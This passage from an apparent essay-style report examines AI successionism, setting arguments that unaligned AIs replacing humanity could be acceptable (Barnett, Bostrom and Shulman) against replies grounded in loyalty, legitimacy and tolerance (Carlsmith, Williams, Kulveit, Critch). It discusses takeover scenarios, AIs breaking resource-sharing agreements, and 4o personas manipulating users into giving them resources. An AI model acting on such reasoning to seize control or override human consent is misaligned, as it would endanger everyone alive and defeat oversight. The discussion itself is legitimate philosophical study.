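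He says that even a paperclipper might be conscious and take real satisfaction in each paperclip. A person's longing for a luxury watch isn't very important morally either, but the person's satisfaction counts. He also argues that consciousness probably isn't a rare fluke. Many people think humans and octopuses are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm more than 530 million years ago. And the leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once, which a machine could presumably do too.

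The octopus is decent evidence that consciousness can arise more than once. But octopuses and people both evolved by natural selection, and both have bodies to feed and protect. Barnett may be right to expect similar pressures on AIs that have to cope with the physical world, but an AI that only writes software doesn't face most of them.

Barnett also argues that humans aren't very impartial, and that few are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which is becoming less common, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as they do with farm animals. They also like to keep wild places wild, even where a data center could support an immense number of happy AIs. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Their AI workers would then be conscious only if conscious workers were cheaper to run, and the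 same would be true in an economy run by AIs. AIs trained on human writing would also probably pick up many human moral ideas.

He concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral by impartial standards. He still supports it for the sake of people alive today, but he rejects concern for the human species beyond concern for its members, which he considers speciesist. He says someone with that concern would delay a cure for aging by a century, and accept billions of early deaths, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

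Readers objected that alignment keeps options open. If happy AIs would make better use of the stars, humans could decide later to let them have the stars, but humans couldn't undo an AI takeover. Barnett replied that this favors human control only if there is something great about human values, and he doesn't see what that would be.

Critics such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagree with *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* about where most of the value would come from. In one reply, a critic argues that most future beings won't exist for the sake of economic production, and that people who reflect heavily on what to do with their wealth will become more altruistic. Workers who happen to enjoy their jobs have lives only as good as production requires, while someone who set out to create good lives could make them much better and create far more of them. Even a small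 amount of altruistic spending might then outweigh all the good an economy produced by accident. But AIs might be altruists too, and the critic admitted that none of these considerations makes a clear and strong case against unaligned AI.

Another reader asked why Barnett worries about animals on factory farms but not about AIs at work. The reader thought that pain might be too crude to motivate a very intelligent mind, but that fear and stress could still be useful. If so, an AI civilization full of frightened workers could be worse than an empty universe.

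### A worked comparison

A hypothetical example shows how the verdict depends on these disagreements. Suppose a human future and an AI future each have 100 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of value if spent on good conscious lives and none if spent on anything else. Suppose also that the AI future is worth nothing if the AIs aren't conscious. The value of the human future is then the number of units people spend on good lives, and the expected value of the AI future is the number AIs spend on such lives multiplied by the probability that AIs are conscious.

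| Assumption | Humans spend on good lives | AIs spend on good lives | Chance AIs are conscious | Value of human future | Value of AI future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| AIs are probably conscious | 10 | 30 | 80% | 10 | 24 |
| People also become more altruistic | 40 | 30 | 80% | 40 | 24 |
| AIs are conscious paperclippers | 10 | 1 | 80% | 10 | 0.8 |

With the spending in the first row, the AI future is better once the chance that the AIs are conscious exceeds one in three. In the last row, consciousness hardly matters, because a paperclipper that loved its work would still turn most of the universe into paperclips, which can't enjoy anything. This is why proof that AIs are conscious wouldn't do much to reassure Yudkowsky.

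Suffering can also reverse the result. If the AIs in the second row spent another 20 units on lives as miserable as the good ones are happy, their future would be worth 80 percent of 10, which is 8, and the human future would again be worth more. Humans might create a lot of misery too.

People may also do worse than the table assumes. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that a near-ideal future is fragile even without an AI takeover. One reason is that value may be the product of several factors, such as how many beings there are and how well they live. If humanity got halfway on each of five such factors, it would achieve only 1/32 (about 3 percent) of the best possible result. An essay from Forethought, MacAskill's research group, accordingly argues that handing the future to AIs that pursue the good only has to lead to a better outcome than would happen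 otherwise, not a perfect one.

### Carlsmith on trusting other people

So far this report has treated humans as a single group with one set of values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this assumption in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays about how agents with different values should treat one another and share power.

Carlsmith calls the outlook behind Yudkowsky's fears "deep atheism." Ordinary atheists think no perfect being stands behind the universe, so they have no reason to trust nature to produce good things. Deep atheists don't trust intelligence to do so either. They expect advanced civilizations to agree about mathematics but not about values, just as a chess program will never start helping the poor, however much it improves. They conclude that someone with the right values has to steer the future, and that anyone with different values is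 a threat. In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith said some versions of deep atheism look pretty plausible to him, but he worries about where it leads.

The trouble comes from the general argument for fragility. Two sets of values can lead to much the same actions in everyday life but completely different ones when someone has the power to rearrange all the matter in the universe. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Scott Alexander, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity, but if they take their principles to the limit, the utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin and the believers spend all their time singing hymns inside giant jeweled cubes.

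This argument applies to people as well as AIs. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with the endlessly repeated bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless, so by Yudkowsky's standards they are practically paperclippers. Soares expects AIs to go wrong because their minds will be messy and their final goals will depend on how they resolve their own contradictions. Carlsmith notes that this is largely true of people too. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, a deep atheist can trust only their present self, since even reading a book could slightly change their values by tomorrow.

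A natural reply is that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith finds this convenient and says nobody has yet defended it. He doesn't accept the bleak conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they ran the universe. But if differences between humans are fairly harmless, perhaps modest errors in an AI's values are less disastrous than Yudkowsky fears. Hanson draws a similar parallel between AIs and future humans to reassure people, while Carlsmith uses it to draw attention to the balance of power.

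People have never shared exactly the same values, and they get along partly because nobody has the power to impose theirs on everyone. Carlsmith appeals to this experience in the lecture and in an essay titled "Being nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclipper). If your neighbor spends every weekend listening to noise music in the backyard, you aren't entitled to rearrange the yard to produce more pleasure. Tolerance has limits, though, and the neighbor isn't allowed to torture anyone there.

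Carlsmith points out that a paperclip-maximizing AI that kills everyone, steals and overthrows governments acts wrongly whatever it goes on to build. He thinks a pure utilitarian with unlimited power might also ignore such boundaries, because the atoms in existing people could make happier beings. Tolerance has practical advantages too, since it lets agents with different goals cooperate instead of fighting. It also limits what people may do to AIs. Carlsmith accepts some deliberate shaping of future minds, but says current training methods would be unacceptable if anyone used them on humans.

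One reader thought Carlsmith still conceded too much to the fear of other minds. If every powerful being with different values made the world worse for you, ordinary population growth would be bad for you too. But the reader doubted that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. The reader argued that AIs that joined human society might likewise be no worse than extra people, unless they were warlike or banded together against humans.

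Carlsmith wants to prevent an AI takeover because he takes that exception seriously. People who live among far more powerful agents that care nothing for them should expect bad treatment. He thinks good agents need enough power to protect themselves, though they don't need to rule the universe. Having many rival AIs wouldn't be enough to protect humans, because AIs with different goals, such as making staples or making thumbtacks, could still trade with each other after all the humans were dead.

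In the first essay of the series, Carlsmith describes Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to carry bear spray, and in 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to approach the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to forget that fellow creatures can still be dangerous. He thinks it is right to approach some AIs as fellow creatures too.

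## The case for taking humanity's side

Carlsmith's reasons for stopping an AI takeover would also protect AIs from people. Many opponents of succession want a stronger reason, one for siding with humans because they are human. Some say that loyalty to one's own kind doesn't need to be justified from a cosmic standpoint. Others say that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence, even if the universe might be better for it. Some distrust successionism because it is so convenient for the people who build AI.

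### Loyalty to our own kind

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that appeared in 2006, three years after his death. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view.
2. People who put humans first therefore needn't claim that humans matter more in some absolute sense. They need only mean that humans matter more to us.
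3. Being human already works as a reason in ordinary moral thought. If there are people inside a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are.
4. Critics would rather base moral status on traits such as rationality and self-awareness, but we value those traits from a human point of view too.
5. Loyalty to our species is therefore no worse a starting point than the traits the critics prefer.

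The first step also counts against successionism, since it leaves no cosmic viewpoint from which we could be proud of Sutton's great transition. But a follower of Sidgwick can reject that step without believing that the universe has a point of view, by saying that pain is simply bad, no matter who feels it or who cares about it. Williams regarded such claims as leftovers from a religious picture of the world, but his essay doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher Christopher Grau, who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), adds that if there are such facts about what we have reason to care about, one might be that humans have reason to care about humanity.

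Williams ends with a thought experiment about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid people, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, decide that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't see how people who have renounced loyalty to their species could be sure of their objections to this, which might just be one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

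The aliens' first plan resembles the handover that AI companies argued about in 2026, and the second is successionism. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who made "speciesism" a familiar word, answered Williams in 2009: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever see our removal as the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own species, just as we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe or race. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggests that self-interest might justify resisting the aliens. Grau points out that Savulescu thereby gives up on finding a moral reason to resist.

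The thought experiment doesn't refute Singer, because he accepts the conclusion that Williams finds intolerable. It also makes collaboration look more reasonable than it would be in practice, because Williams stipulates that his aliens are wise and benevolent, which nobody can simply assume about a real AI.

Singer compares favoring humans to racism. Williams points out that racists invent false claims about other people's intelligence or character when they have to justify themselves, while people who rescue humans first don't make anything up. Savulescu replies that racists could also drop the excuses and appeal to loyalty alone. He is right, so being honest about a loyalty isn't enough to make it respectable.

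A better reply to the comparison with racism is that loyalty doesn't require denying outsiders' moral status. A mother who feeds her own children first needn't think other children's hunger matters less, and she still may not steal their food. Racists, by contrast, have enslaved and robbed the people they excluded. Grau, who finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling, holds that being human can count morally even if some nonhumans have equal or higher status. On this view, people could refuse to let AIs replace them and still owe those AIs decent treatment.

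In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares replacing humanity to replacing one's relatives, and says that biology hardwired her preference for her own kind. One reader replied that biology had also given them an urge to hurt people who oppose them, which they work hard to suppress. Panickssery makes a better argument in the discussion below her essay. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family, but she does expect them to agree that everyone may prefer their own. People can accept that rule whichever family they belong to. But AIs could adopt it too, and they might be much stronger than we are.

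### Which minds are our own

Panickssery doesn't want humanity to stay as it is, and would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as she thinks happened when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept a flawless simulation in which her uploaded family lived and evolved at enormous speed. She seems to care more about descent and consent than about remaining biological.

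Savulescu also asks us to suppose we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we wouldn't much care, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that most people have never used "human being" to mean a genetic code, and that the silicon half would still be human in the everyday sense. On this view, Williams's position doesn't depend on biology. But if people made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, perhaps some AIs can be too.

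In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks proposes that a rational agent should care about others in proportion to how much of the agent's pattern they carry, meaning things like memories, relationships, values and shared history. If w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1, the agent should maximize the sum of c × w over all beings. An egoist sets c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone.

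To measure connectedness, Hendrycks suggests breaking the pattern into pieces of information and dividing the credit for each piece among all who hold it. If only you and a friend remember a summer you spent together, your friend gets half the credit for that memory. A billion AIs that all know English each get almost no credit for knowing it.

Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. A utilitarian might have to approve the sale, but Hendrycks calls it a betrayal because the machine has no part in the city's history or relationships.

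Invented numbers show how the formula resists replacement. Suppose a million people each have a wellbeing of 10, and 20 percent of their community's pattern is generic, such as a common language. Their connectedness adds up to 1, so the community scores 10. Then 99 million barely happy AIs arrive, each with a wellbeing of 1, and share only the generic part. They get 99 percent of the credit for that part, and the score falls to about 8.2. Adding more such AIs would barely change the score.

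The formula works much less well against extremely happy AIs. If each newcomer had a wellbeing of 1,000, the score would rise to about 206, and it would still be 200 if the original million people then disappeared. Hendrycks could reply that such AIs would share far less than 20 percent of our pattern, but that is hard to defend for AIs that learned from human writing. He also sketches a variant in which no gain elsewhere could make up for destroying an irreplaceable person. That variant protects people mainly through its ban on destroying them, rather than through connectedness.

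By this measure, an assistant that has shared years of private conversation with you could also count for more than a human stranger abroad. Hendrycks welcomes this because he hopes that AIs with deep ties to particular people will protect them as part of themselves. Someone who wants to defend all of humanity should be less pleased, since a hermit may count as less "ours" than a popular chatbot.

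### Who has the right to decide

An argument from legitimacy doesn't require anyone to settle which minds are ours. It has four steps:

1. Replacing humanity would affect everyone, and nobody could reverse it.
2. The case for doing so rests on a theory of value that most people don't share.
3. No group may stake everyone else's existence on its own theory of value.
4. Nobody may therefore bring about succession without very broad consent, even if the theory happens to be true.

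In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes policies to address this kind of concern. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the companies to build powerful tools instead. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The former congressman Brad Carson made a similar appeal at Faggella's symposium on worthy successors. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he said, according to Vox.

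The third step restricts many people besides successionists. A company that risks extinction to cure cancer, or just to beat a rival, also gambles with other people's lives. So does anyone who would impose an irreversible handover to AI because they are confident it would govern better.

Andrew Critch's estimates suggest that few people might be making the decision. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that AI development leads to human extinction at about 85 percent. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of an early system and the other 50 to a slower process in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. He called that process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans" and expected 1 to 10 percent of people to tolerate it, so at least 90 percent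 would not have agreed.

Critch also guessed, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers are okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. If he is even roughly right, making AIs obedient won't be enough, because some would obey people who don't mind human extinction. He therefore wants countries to agree to give permanent priority to industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, and he intends his own health company to help.

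To find out what people want, Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence in *Life 3.0*. In some, people live alongside powerful AIs, such as a benevolent dictator or a protector god that helps while staying out of sight. In others, people keep an AI enslaved, use a surveillance state to ban AI research, or return to a preindustrial life. In still others, AIs conquer humanity or keep a few humans in a zoo. In "Descendants", the scenario closest to successionism, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people feel about the AIs as parents feel about a child who surpasses them.

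The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran an online survey alongside the book and collected nearly 15,000 answers. Respondents chose to take part and were presumably unusually interested in AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what humanity wants. The institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults is more useful. In it, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none at all, while only 5 percent favored fast development with little regulation. The institute isn't a neutral pollster, and people who worry about safety might still welcome a successor they knew to be kind. Even so, the poll offers little evidence of public support for AI succeeding humanity.

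A successionist can object that polls leave out minds that don't exist yet. If AIs might one day number in the trillions, the majority in today's polls is a tiny share of everyone with something at stake. Shiller's argument relies on future generations in much the same way. But the polls leave out future humans too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people alive now have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all the humans who might follow. Possible AIs and possible humans can't both get everything, but waiting at least keeps both futures open. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might someday choose some kind of handover.

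Consent also has to be genuine. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though the personas hadn't necessarily made any progress in moral philosophy. If a superintelligence talked most people into stepping aside, their consent might show only that it was persuasive.

But the legitimacy argument doesn't entitle humans to rule forever. Once some AIs are moral patients, their consent matters too, and humans who always overruled them would be disregarding others' consent, as they accuse successionists of doing. One way to look for common ground is to ask, as Critch does in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each were trying to give the same answer as the others. Such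 verdicts could help, but Williams warned that even principles we shared with aliens might not tell us how to live together.

### A convenient belief

Kulveit spends most of his essay explaining why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the argument that it could end human control, and they also want to see themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will outdo them, dread a catastrophe, and want to be on the winning side of history. Most of them grew up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort, because if AIs are our worthy children and their arrival is inevitable, the builders are heroes and the future will be good.

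That may well be why some people find successionism attractive, but it doesn't make the idea false. A homeowner who can't afford a new roof has a strong motive to believe the old one is sound, but it may be sound anyway, and the way to find out is to inspect it. Kulveit says he isn't assessing whether successionist claims are true, although he thinks they are false and dangerous and lists counterarguments in an appendix.

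His account weakens the evidence that AI builders' belief in successionism provides for it. Suppose 10 percent of builders would become successionists if the view were true, and 9 percent would do so even if it were false, because it is comforting. Learning that a builder believes it should then hardly change anyone's mind. His account doesn't weaken Shiller's premises, since readers can check them without knowing how Shiller feels about his work.

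One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that much the same argument could explain the appeal of AI safety, whose supporters can see themselves as saving the world. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about the spread of doom. Loyalty to humanity is also open to suspicion, because evolution would have made us fond of our own kind whether or not we had good reason to be. Williams could accept this, since he never claimed that our preference for humanity is justified from a cosmic standpoint.

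### How much the deaths count

People can oppose a violent AI takeover without any special loyalty to humans. Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Some philosophers, including Torres with some qualifications, think human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Others think the absence of humans would be a further loss, because there would be no more art, science or happy human lives. A third group thinks the world would be better without us, but nearly all of them still condemn killing people to bring that about.

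A takeover that killed everyone would end more than 8 billion lives, and a strictly impartial judge has to count every one of them. Successionists who talk only about the civilization that would follow leave out a large harm that their own standard requires them to include.

How much the cosmic standpoint protects people depends on how the judge weighs the future. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives, which is more than 10^48 for every person now alive. A judge who adds up lives could approve of almost any massacre that made such a future even slightly more likely. A judge who considers only the process by which the future comes about would never approve of a massacre for that reason, but would also see nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely stopped having children. Neither judge values humanity's continued existence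 for its own sake.

### A small share for humans

Bostrom and Shulman look for an arrangement that both standpoints could accept. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they describe several ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. It might run much faster than a brain and so fit more experience into each year, enjoy pleasures far beyond the human range, or copy itself using few resources. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest.

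The third policy is about 99.99 percent as good as the second by impartial standards. From an ordinary human point of view, Bostrom and Shulman think it might be at least 90 percent as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world vastly richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy.

The arithmetic is the same as when humans kept a tiny share of the Sun's energy, and it barely depends on how happy the digital minds are. If human lives are worth living, reserving a fraction of the resources for humans can't reduce total wellbeing by more than that fraction. The loss would therefore be less than 0.01 percent even if digital minds got a million times more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.

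A reader of Panickssery's essay proposed a similar deal that would divide the universe by distance. People with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light-years, and people with cosmic values would get the rest, out to 45 billion. If matter is spread evenly, the ordinary share is about 0.001 percent of the matter. Another reader thought we could reach only about 10 billion light-years out, which would raise the share to 0.1 percent.

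Both proposals assume that people mainly want resources. Someone who wants humanity to govern itself needs to know who makes the laws in the human region and whether anyone outside can overrule them. Some disagreements are about what happens on the other side of the border. As a third reader pointed out, filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another. AIs might feel the same way about how humans treat animals or other AIs.

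The hardest problem is enforcement. Once super-beneficiaries control 99.99 percent of everything, humans can't make them keep the agreement. A strict utilitarian AI would also have a reason to break it, because in a universe with room for 10^58 lives, the human share of 0.01 percent has room for 10^54. The split is safe only if the AIs value respecting boundaries for its own sake, as Carlsmith hopes good agents will, or would lose something by breaking the agreement.

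Hendrycks suggests that discarding humanity might damage AIs' reputations. An AI that discards a weaker partner shows every other AI that it keeps its promises only while the balance of power holds. Since today's most advanced AI will eventually be obsolete, it has reason to want a norm that protects the obsolete. He grants that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent. It also works only if the other AIs see humans as partners rather than as something like wildlife on a building site. People would have to establish that status while AIs still need something from them.
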